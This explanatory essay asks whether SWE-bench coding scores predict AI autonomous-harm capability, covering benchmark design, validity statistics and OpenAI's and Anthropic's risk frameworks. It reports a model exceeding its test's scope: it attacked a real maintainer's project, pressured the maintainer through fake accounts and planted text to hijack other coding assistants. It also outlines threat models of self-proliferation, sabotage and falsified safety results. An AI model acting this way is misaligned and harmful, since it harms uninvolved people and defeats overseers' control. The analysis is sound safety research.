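# Do coding benchmarks built from GitHub issues predict which AI systems are more capable of autonomous harm?

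## What the benchmarks test and what counts as autonomous harm

SWE-bench tests how well AI systems fix faults in real software. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released it in 2023, using tasks from GitHub, a website where many programmers keep their code and discuss it in public. A system's score is the share of tasks it solves. AI developers began routinely reporting these scores with new models, mostly as evidence of how useful a model would be to programmers. Some developers and researchers also treated the scores as a sign of danger, reasoning that a system able to solve software problems on its own might also be able to break into computers or escape its developer's control. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented an improved version of the benchmark as one of several measures of a risk the company called "model autonomy".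 Whether the scores are a sound measure of danger depends on what the tasks contain and what "danger" means.

### How a resolved issue becomes a graded task

GitHub stores a project's code in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer submits a fix as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject. Many pull requests include new tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one.

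Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from this record. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python, and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests with and without the fix, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests relied on a function introduced by the human fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

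For each task, the system receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file listing which lines to remove and which to add. It sees neither the human fix nor the tests. A grading program restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch fixes the bug. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, so a failure means the patch has broken something else. The system gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. In the median task, the human fix changes about 15 lines within a single function, and the patch must pass one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

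The score reflects the performance of a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues gave each model a selection of files and asked for a patch, and the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Later systems work as agents that search the code, edit files, run programs and try again. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold.

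### One small task: the kernS bug

OpenAI's 2024 post includes a task its reviewers considered well made, taken from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. SymPy often simplifies expressions as it reads them, and the result can look very different from what the user typed. The documentation on SymPy Gamma suggests the function kernS for users who want to avoid this.

The issue describes a crash in kernS on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. It quotes the line where the crash happens, `hit = kern in s`, and the error message, which states that the variable `kern` was used before it had a value. The system receives only the issue and the codebase, which averages about 678,000 lines for SymPy tasks. It has to find the function, work out why some inputs reach that line with `kern` still unset, and change the code to prevent this.

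The hidden fail-to-pass test adds one line, which calls kernS on the expression from the issue and checks that the answer equals 2x/(x−1). The test fails on the old code because the call crashes. Properly repaired code passes it and must also pass the older tests. An annotator commented that the test covers all possible solutions, which is true in the sense that it rejects no correct one. But it might accept a wrong one, since a patch that handled only this expression as a special case would also pass, as long as it broke nothing else.

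### The original, Verified and Pro

Three versions of the benchmark matter for questions of risk.

| Version | Tasks | Languages | Size of the human fix | Estimated time for an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | Python | 33 lines on average, median about 15 | 78% under an hour |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | Python | about 17 lines on average in one sample | 91% under an hour |
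| SWE-Bench Pro (2025) | 1,865, of which 731 public | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript (public set) | 107 lines on average, across four files | up to "hours to days" |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many of the original tasks were unfair. It had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and discarded the 68% in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, such as a vague issue or a test that would reject correct fixes. The reviewers also estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and more than an hour for 45. Those 45 tasks make up the hard subset, which the AI developer Anthropic later used in risk assessments.

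The tasks in Verified are small. The 17-line average in the table comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that only three are estimated to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. In a check that Brand and Denain cite, METR had engineers attempt six of the tasks, and four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain also note that six tasks are too few to settle the matter, and an engineer new to a project will be slower than one who knows it.

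*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor from the data company Scale AI. It leaves out fixes of only a few lines and draws on 41 repositories, including 18 private ones bought from startups. Scale AI keeps 858 tasks secret to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. It publishes results for the 276 tasks from startup code, but not the tasks themselves. Grading uses the same two sets of tests as before. The main change is to the task descriptions. People rewrote these and added a list of requirements, along with any function names that the tests expect. The tasks therefore require more code than those in Verified but leave the system less to infer about what the user wants.

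The scaffold still affects scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a bare command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex tool. For the older GPT-5, the gap was about 25%. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, citing broken tests and memorised answers, and recommended Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

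### Four cases of autonomous harm

None of these tasks involves harming anyone, so autonomous harm needs a separate definition. Here it means serious damage by an AI system that carries out most of the steps itself, whether or not a person set the goal. The definition covers a thief who tells an agent to rob a bank's customers and leaves it to work overnight, but not one who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and does the rest by hand.

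Cyberattacks run by agents are the form of autonomous harm with the clearest real example, though that attack was only attempted. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of several models, among them Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model went outside the hacking challenge staff had set and attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. It submitted a malicious code change to a real person's project, which the staff had not chosen as a target, and set up several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants into unintended actions.

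The remaining cases are better known from forecasts. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes self-proliferation, in which an AI agent copies its own software from the developer's computers onto the internet, acquires resources there and keeps improving itself. The agent needs different skills to get past the developer's security, find machines to run on and obtain what it needs to keep them running, and failure at any one step could stop it.

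Automating AI research is a less obvious kind of harm, because research harms nobody by itself. Clymer and colleagues consider most of a laboratory's research and engineering automated when losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. They worry that people may then no longer understand how the company builds and checks its models, and that dangerous abilities may advance faster than governments and safety teams can respond. For the danger of rapid advances, they set a second and possibly higher threshold, which is met when agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. They are unsure whether such rapid improvement will occur.

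Autonomous harm also includes acting against the developer's wishes. An agent working inside an AI company could falsify the results of a safety experiment or insert bugs into the code. If assigned to monitor other models, it could fail to report their harmful behaviour. Clymer and colleagues also describe agents that divert computing power meant for experiments to unapproved research. This category overlaps with other kinds of autonomous harm, since an agent that copies itself outside the company is usually acting against its developer's wishes too.

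Much of the literature uses a narrower term, loss of control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking by AI agents, uses it for situations where people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. Autonomous harm is broader because it includes damage by a system that obeys its user throughout. Even loss of control can begin with an order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that someone might design or instruct a system to undermine human control.

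### Ability, propensity and opportunity

Ability is what a system can do when it tries, with a good scaffold and enough time. Propensity is how readily it does harm it is able to do, including by going along with a harmful request. Opportunity is what its surroundings permit, which depends on its accounts and tools, its internet connection, and the checks on its work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) bases its advice to policymakers almost entirely on these outside conditions, because researchers have not agreed on which abilities and propensities would lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

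The Mythos 5 incident shows how the three differ. The model could write a malicious code change and run a campaign around it. It was ready to do so, and wrongly stated in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also had a route to the real internet. When Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation, Mythos 5 still had the ability and propensity to attack, and did so again, but a simulator without internet access stood in for the outside world, so the attacks reached nobody.

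In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar division, borrowed from criminology, to score models. They multiply a model's scores for misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, so a value near zero on any factor pulls the total towards zero, however high the others are. Monitoring evasion covers things the model does to escape notice, such as deception, whereas opportunity, as defined above, also depends on how well the people around the model have secured their systems.

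SWE-bench measures only ability, because the system has permission to change the code, has good reason to do it well, and harms nobody if it succeeds.

### Three claims about the scores

People who use coding scores to judge danger may be relying on any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The ordering claim is that systems with higher SWE-bench scores are generally also better at dangerous tasks. Researchers can check this by running many systems on both SWE-bench and dangerous-capability tests, which measure skills a system would need to cause harm, such as breaking into computers.

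The rule-out claim is that a low enough score shows that a system lacks a dangerous ability. A high score would then call for a closer look, but would not by itself prove that the system has the ability.

The likelihood claim goes furthest. It holds that the score indicates how probable it is that a system will cause harm.

The ordering claim can be true while the rule-out claim is false, because the ordering claim allows for exceptions. Suppose that ten systems fall in the same order for coding and for hacking, except that the weakest coder is the fifth-weakest hacker. Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orders match exactly, is still 0.88. Someone who used the coding scores to guess which of two systems hacks better would usually be right, but if they cleared the lowest scorer as harmless, they would be clearing a better hacker than four of the others. This could happen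 if a developer trained a model heavily on hacking and neglected ordinary repairs.

Even if hacking skill always rises with the coding score, systems could become dangerous at a score of 20% or of 80%, and only direct tests of hacking could show which. The rule-out claim also needs a fair measurement. GPT-4's 2.7% with a poor scaffold would have been a bad guide to what it could do with a better one. But the rule-out claim could hold even if the ordering claim fails. If all the strongest systems score near the maximum, their scores can't be used to rank them, but a very low score might still be good evidence of weakness.

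The gap is wider for the likelihood claim, because the score leaves out two of the three factors. Suppose one system succeeds in 80% of the attacks it tries but tries only once in 1,000 chances, so it does damage in 0.08% of them. Another succeeds in 40% and tries once in 100 chances, so it does damage in 0.4%. The second system is five times as likely to do damage per chance, although any good test of ability would rank it lower. The factors may also depend on one another. A company might give a more capable system access to more accounts and supervise it less, and coding scores would then rise along with opportunity. That link would come from the company's decisions, and it could change without any change in the model.

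## The argument that solving issues measures ability to do harm

SWE-bench doesn't measure propensity or opportunity, so an argument from its scores to danger has to rest on ability. OpenAI gave a short version of this argument in 2024, when it described completing software engineering tasks autonomously as "a key component" of its Medium level of model-autonomy risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes model capability as a common stand-in for risk among AI developers. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

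1. Fixing GitHub issues requires planning, using tools, searching through unfamiliar systems and correcting mistakes.
2. Autonomous harm requires the same abilities.
3. Differences in these abilities account for most of the differences between AI systems, both in how many issues they fix and in how much harm they could do.
4. So a system that fixes more issues can generally do more harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise, which is easy to overlook. Pilots and taxi drivers both need good eyesight, but among people who all see well, an eye test wouldn't show who is the better pilot.

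The first two premises are plausible. Repairing something like the kernS bug takes searching, guesswork and repeated attempts, and so does breaking into a company's network. An attacking agent would explore unfamiliar machines, guess at a weakness, test the guess and learn from the error messages. The overlap is greater when the danger comes from automating AI research. Clymer and colleagues count running experiments, building infrastructure and security engineering as parts of that research, so writing and repairing code is part of the dangerous activity itself.

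### The case for using the scores

SWE-bench has practical advantages that few other tests share. Its tasks come from real projects. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A program grades the answers, so testing another model costs little and needs no expert judges. Developers have published scores for many models, so models can be compared across companies and years. The tasks also take many steps, unlike exam questions. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes SWE-bench and its variants as having long been the best measures of a model's general ability to act as an agent.

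Direct evidence about dangerous behaviour is also thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. The reviewers rated none of the 19 highly on external validity, which is how well test results carry over to actual use. Someone who rejects coding scores as a guide to danger therefore can't simply turn to well-proven direct tests instead.

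### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they can't observe intelligence or personality directly and must infer them from tests. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its scores support claims about what it is supposed to measure, and predictive validity, meaning that its scores forecast later outcomes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats AI agents' performance in real deployment as the outcome to predict.

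The further a claim goes beyond what a test measures, the more evidence it needs. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It can probably also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but the result is much weaker support for the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, since reasoning involves much more than competition problems. Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. The claim that such models are also better at stealing money or evading shutdown goes much further beyond the test.

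One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. Two mathematics tests should rank models similarly, and each should agree less with a history test. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if mathematics scores agreed as closely with history scores as with each other, there would be little reason to think either test measured mathematical skill in particular. The argument from coding to harm could still hold if SWE-bench had this fault, provided that SWE-bench mostly measures general problem-solving ability and harm depends on the same ability. But coding scores would then have no special connection with danger, and any other good test of general ability might work as well.

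Predictive validity is harder to establish because serious autonomous harm has been rare and nobody can responsibly cause it to check a forecast. Researchers can instead compare benchmark scores with results from dangerous-capability tests, such as a staged hacking exercise. This requires two inferences, first from fixing issues to doing well in the exercise, and then from doing well in the exercise to being able to attack a defended network. Close agreement between the benchmark and the exercise supports only the first inference.

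### The one-factor model

The third premise can be put in mathematical form. The simplest version assumes that each model has one general ability, and that each test draws on it to some degree:

score of model *i* on test *j* = (loading of test *j* × ability of model *i*) + a part specific to model *i* on test *j*

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on general ability. The specific part covers everything else, including luck and familiarity with subjects such as Django in a coding test or network protocols in a hacking test.

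Now standardise the scores and the ability, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume too that the specific parts are unrelated to general ability and to each other. The correlation between two standardised tests is the average product of their scores. When the two formulas are multiplied out, every term that contains a specific part averages to zero. What remains is the two loadings times the average of ability squared, which is 1. So:

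correlation between tests *j* and *k* = loading of *j* × loading of *k*

For example, if coding has a loading of 0.9 on general ability and hacking has a loading of 0.8, their correlation is 0.72. If hacking depends mostly on specialised knowledge and has a loading of only 0.3, the correlation is 0.27. A coding test may therefore measure general ability very well and still predict hacking poorly.

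Some evidence supports a general factor in language models. Kearns describes a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which a single factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Two tests with that loading would correlate at 0.66 through the factor alone. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a test of knowledge and a test of reasoning often ranked the models as similarly as two tests of reasoning did. But they left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so the 56 benchmarks included neither SWE-bench nor any realistic hacking exercise.

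Kearns suspects that the general factor largely reflects model size, because bigger models tend to do better on most tests. Coding and hacking scores could then rise together even if the two activities had little in common, and the link might weaken among models of the same size. Kearns also points out that published models are an unrepresentative sample, since developers may hold back those that do badly in internal tests. The models in use also change quickly, so a correlation from one year may not last into the next. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns among models released before and after October 2024, which somewhat eases that last concern.

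The assumption that the specific parts are unrelated may also be wrong. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor as subject of which tests would rank models alike. Something similar could happen with agents. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed SWE-bench tasks because they couldn't operate the tools in the scaffold. Those models would probably also fail a hacking test that used the same tools. The two scores would then agree partly because of the tools, even though an attacker with a better scaffold wouldn't have that problem.

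### Similar models and restricted range

Even a strong general factor helps little in comparing models of nearly equal ability, because skills specific to each test then account for more of the difference between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that coding and hacking scores correlate at 0.9 across all models, which would happen if both tests had a loading of about 0.95 on the general factor. Suppose also that coding scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across all models, but only 5 points among the top ones.

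In standardised units, a model's hacking score equals *r* times its coding score plus a remainder, where *r* is the correlation and the remainder has a variance of 1 − *r*². Looking only at top models shrinks the spread of coding scores to a fraction *u* of what it was, here a quarter. The remainder varies as much as before. The correlation among the top models is therefore:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.225 / √(0.19 + 0.051) ≈ 0.46

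The effect on rankings is easier to picture. Pick two models at random. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that the better coder is also the better hacker is:

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The chance of ranking two systems correctly is about 86% when the correlation is 0.9 and about 65% when it is 0.46, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Defenders of the scores can reply that many safety decisions don't require ranking models with similar scores. A company may want to know whether its new model is far ahead of the last one, and under the same assumptions the scores are more reliable for this purpose. If two models' coding scores differ by *d* standard deviations of the full range, the probability that the higher scorer is the better hacker is Φ(*rd* / √(2(1 − *r*²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability exceeds 99% for a gap of 40 percentage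 points and is about 64% for a gap of 5 points.

A harder test can also separate models that score close to the maximum on an easier one. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists scores on SWE-bench Verified of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the two models scored 80.0% and 69.2%, so the gap grew from 6.4 points to 10.8. But if two models have the same general ability and differ only in their knowledge of hacking, no coding test, however hard, can show which is better at hacking.

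### Training for the test

Developers choose how to train their models, and they have an obvious incentive to raise scores that customers and journalists watch. A company could train a model on thousands of bug fixes like those in SWE-bench. This would raise the part of the score specific to coding, but the model's general ability, and with it its skill at hacking, might barely change. Salaudeen and colleagues compare this to "teaching to the test" in schools. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for software engineering work other than fixing issues, acknowledges that future models may become too closely fitted to its grading criteria or projects.

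Training for the test distorts rankings if some developers do it more than others. If it added 10 points to every model's score, the order would stay the same, but fixed thresholds would go out of date because a score of 60% would reflect less general ability than it used to. In the invented example, general ability accounts for 90% of the variance in coding scores and test-specific skill for 10%. If uneven training tripled the test-specific variance, the coding test's loading on general ability would fall from 0.95 to 0.87, and its correlation with hacking from 0.9 to 0.82. That loss is modest across all models, but in a comparison of only the leading models it would add to the much larger loss from restricted range.

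The best reply is that practice at fixing real bugs may teach skills that are useful elsewhere. Salaudeen and colleagues note that when a new training method improves results on several benchmarks, it tends to improve results on new tasks too. Experiments could test whether this extends to hacking by training a model to fix bugs and measuring whether it gets better at hacking.

Inflated coding scores are a minor problem for a rule-out test, since they only lead people to examine some weak systems more closely than necessary. A system that is skilled at hacking but poor at fixing ordinary bugs is still the greater problem, because the test could wrongly rule it out.

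### Steps that issue fixing leaves out

Autonomous harm can require many abilities that fixing bugs does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the abilities that matter for loss of control: acting and planning autonomously, evading oversight, persuading people, earning or seizing money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research. SWE-bench tests planning and some of the skills used in cyberattacks and research, but it never requires a system to pass a bank's identity check or evade a security team that is trying to remove it. Its tasks are also short. Engineers could do most of those in SWE-bench Verified within an hour, while an agent spreading across the internet might have to keep working for weeks. Clymer and colleagues caution that trends on short tasks may not predict performance on longer ones.

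Other benchmarks did little to fill these gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well benchmarks cover the risks named in European AI law, found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research among the 194,955 it analysed.

One missing ability can limit the harm an agent does, however well it codes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts to break into a payment system but passes the identity check needed to collect the money only 2% of the time. If the two steps are independent, it completes both in 1.8% of attempts, and succeeding at every break-in would raise that only to 2%.

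In a more careful version of the argument, each step of an attack has its own measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method for choosing the most relevant test for each step, such as a coding benchmark for the step of writing malware. In its first results, however, the study used one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, for every step, including some to which they were not directly relevant.

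The missing steps are a stronger objection for self-proliferation than for sabotage or automated research. An agent that sabotages experiments inside an AI company already has computers and accounts, so it needs no money and faces no identity check. Skill at one step can also sometimes replace another. For example, an agent that is good enough at breaking into machines has less need to rent them.

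If a harm requires both the abilities that SWE-bench tests and others, a system that lacks the tested abilities can't carry it out, whatever else it can do. A low score can therefore rule out that harm, unless there is a way to do it without the tested abilities. For example, a person could give the agent finished attack software and leave it to choose targets and run the program.

### Ability without willingness

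The argument's conclusion leaves out a system's propensity to do harm. Huang and colleagues found that capability alone could not explain the differences in risk among the 13 models they tested.

However, when a person directs a model to do harm, that person supplies the motive. The model may refuse to help, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that attackers can get around a closed model's safeguards or use a modified version of a model whose weights are public. After that, the model's abilities limit the damage more than its trained preferences do. This reply works for misuse but is much weaker for harm that nobody asked for, such as an agent sabotaging its own developer.

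Another reply is that willingness to do harm may rise with ability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier for attackers to manipulate, or that they misbehave more on their own. If that pattern held generally, a coding score would also give some information about how likely a model is to do harm. But the pattern may not hold, because developers can change how a model behaves without making it less capable.

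Willingness may not be a single quantity. Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same safety property, such as refusing harmful requests, often ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. A model that refuses to write malware might still cheat on an experiment, and a general score for willingness could hide the difference.

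## How AI companies have used the scores in safety decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SWE-bench in formal risk assessments. OpenAI took high scores as a sign that a model had reached a certain level of autonomy, while Anthropic took low scores as evidence that a model had not.

### OpenAI's Medium level

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) said it would grade each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including model autonomy. OpenAI thought a model would need autonomy to escape the company's computers, improve itself or acquire resources.

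A model could reach Medium autonomy in either of two ways. It could complete varied chains of actions and obtain resources, such as by renting a server from Amazon or finishing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. Or it could complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or specially made repository, with a basic scaffold. OpenAI reasoned that a model that could do such coding tasks had a strong understanding of programming and a moderate ability to handle real errors.

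SWE-bench fits the coding route well, and is harder in one respect because its repositories are real and large. A high score was therefore good evidence that a model had reached Medium, but a low score didn't rule this out, since a model that programs poorly might still manage to rent servers and finish paid jobs. In 2024 OpenAI cautioned that the benchmark covered only a "narrow distribution" of the Medium level and needed other tests alongside it.

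OpenAI also repaired the benchmark partly for safety reasons. Tests that reject correct fixes make models look weaker than they are, and in a risk assessment, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks but 33.2% of the tasks in the repaired version, SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

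However, a move from Low to Medium did not prevent a model's release. Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could release any model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The rules became strict at High, which meant a model could do open-ended machine-learning work in a real production codebase and take a significant step towards improving itself. At Critical, it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, escape OpenAI's security or do AI research without human help. All of these abilities go far beyond fixing small, well-specified bugs.

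### OpenAI's later frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in the company's safety work. It also split model autonomy into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures before each major release. The other two became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but for which it set no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI thought it did not yet understand those two dangers well enough to track them.

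The self-improvement thresholds depend on a model's effect on AI research. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that each new generation of models took a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasted several months.

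Under its safety framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset limits. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results. If a model stays below the limits, the group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. Otherwise, the group may ask for "deep dives", such as attempts by experts to draw out the ability or tests by outside organisations. The framework's main text doesn't name any coding benchmark among the automated tests. At the first launch under the framework, OpenAI placed its models o3 and o4-mini below High in every Tracked Category.

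This framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After further tests, the company confirmed that rating, the first of its kind, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. It concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A bug-fixing score could at most have been weak evidence of these abilities.

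OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed that developers write a structured argument about risk before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

### Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic gave coding scores a more definite role. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger protections to specified abilities, and it reports the relevant tests in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sets out three thresholds for autonomy:

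- The checkpoint is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2–8 hours.
- The AI-research threshold is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic.
- The highest threshold is the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

The checkpoint was an early warning. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects models against theft, and to have worked out the dangers at the higher thresholds in more detail. The company was concerned about models' ability to do AI research, both in itself and because it might be an early sign of high autonomy in general.

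Anthropic tested for the checkpoint with the hard subset of SWE-benchVerified. A model passed if it solved more than 50% of the tasks, averaged over 10 runs. Anthropic counted 42 valid tasks in May 2025 and 45 in its *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026).

| Model | Date of system card | Tasks solved | Share | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | more than 21 |
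| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | more than 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | more than 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | more than 22.5 |

None of the four models passed. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had already passed the only other checkpoint test, which involved removing near-duplicate lines from a file, so Anthropic no longer considered it valid for ruling anything out. The later assessments relied only on the hard subset.

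The tasks match the checkpoint only loosely. All but three are estimated to take between one and four hours, so they are mostly shorter than the 2–8 hour tasks they stand for. This makes a rule-out test more cautious, because a model that fails most of the shorter tasks will probably fail most of the longer ones too. The lack of variety is more worrying. The checkpoint covers a wide range of software work, but the hard subset contains only issues from a dozen Python projects, so a model might do badly on it and well on other work.

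The last two results are also too close to the pass mark to mean much. If the 45 tasks are a random sample of all similar issues that take more than an hour, the standard error of a score near 47% is up to √(0.467 × 0.533 / 45) ≈ 0.074, or about 3.3 tasks. Opus 4.5 was 1.5 tasks short of the mark and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.8 short, so either model might have passed on a different sample of 45 issues.

Anthropic tested hacking directly in separate staged exercises. In one of them, Opus 4.5 became the first Claude model to break through a small simulated network without help. Anthropic considered this unsurprising given the model's general progress in coding and long tasks, so it evidently expected hacking and coding skills to improve together.

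### Why Opus 4.5 failed the easier test

Opus 4.5 scored below the checkpoint's pass mark but exceeded most of the limits for the AI-research threshold, which was supposed to be much harder to reach. Anthropic tested for that threshold with two suites of its own. In the first, models mostly had to improve machine-learning code, and in the second they did small research projects based on work by Anthropic's staff.

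| Test | Threshold it serves | Limit | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset | Checkpoint | more than 22.5 of 45 tasks | 21, below |
| Speed up a low-level program | AI research | 100 times faster | 252 times at best, average also above |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | AI research | 4 times faster | 16.5 times, above |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | AI research | score of 12 | 19.5 at best, median also above |
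| Build a scaffold for a weaker model | AI research | score of 0.9 | 0.975 at best, average below |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | AI research | error of 5.3 or less | 5.71, not met |
| Write a compiler for a new language, complex tests | AI research | 90% | 69.4%, below |
| Second suite | AI research | 0.6 | 0.604, above |

Using a test to rule out a dangerous ability assumes that any system with that ability would pass. An AI that could do everything a junior researcher does could presumably also handle most software tasks that take a few hours. So if the hard subset measured that skill well, Opus 4.5's result would have ruled out its having reached the AI-research threshold, as well as the checkpoint. Yet most of the tests designed for the AI-research threshold could no longer rule that out.

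The results don't strictly contradict each other, because passing a rule-out test doesn't prove that a system has the ability. The AI-research tests may have been too easy. Many set a clear numerical target, and a model asked to make a program faster can time each attempt and try again, whereas it can't see the tests in SWE-bench. Some of the gap also comes from how Anthropic counted. The scaffold-building result was above its limit only on the best run, while the hard-subset score is an average. But three of the other results in the first suite were also above the limit on average or in the median run.

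However, the coding test failed as an early warning. It was supposed to reach its threshold first, but it was still below it when most of the later tests had reached theirs. A company that waited for the hard-subset score to reach 50% before preparing for automated research would have started too late. This did no damage in Anthropic's case, because the company was already releasing Opus 4.5 under its ASL-3 protections. But it does weaken the rule-out claim, because a model's ability to fix GitHub issues can lag behind other skills that matter for risk, in which case a low score may give false reassurance.

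### Turning to a staff survey

The automated tests were nearly exhausted, so Anthropic based its decision partly on the opinions of its own staff. It asked 18 technical employees, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool Claude Code, to spend more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. Anthropic had decided to rule out the AI-research threshold only if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of how much it raised their productivity was below threefold.

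The model met both conditions. None of the 18 participants thought it could fully replace a junior researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with significant reservations. The median participant reported a productivity gain of 100%, or twice as much work. The mean gain was 220%, or 3.2 times as much work, so a rule based on the mean would have given the opposite result. Most participants said they would rather lose the model than Claude Code, which suggests that much of the gain came from the scaffold.

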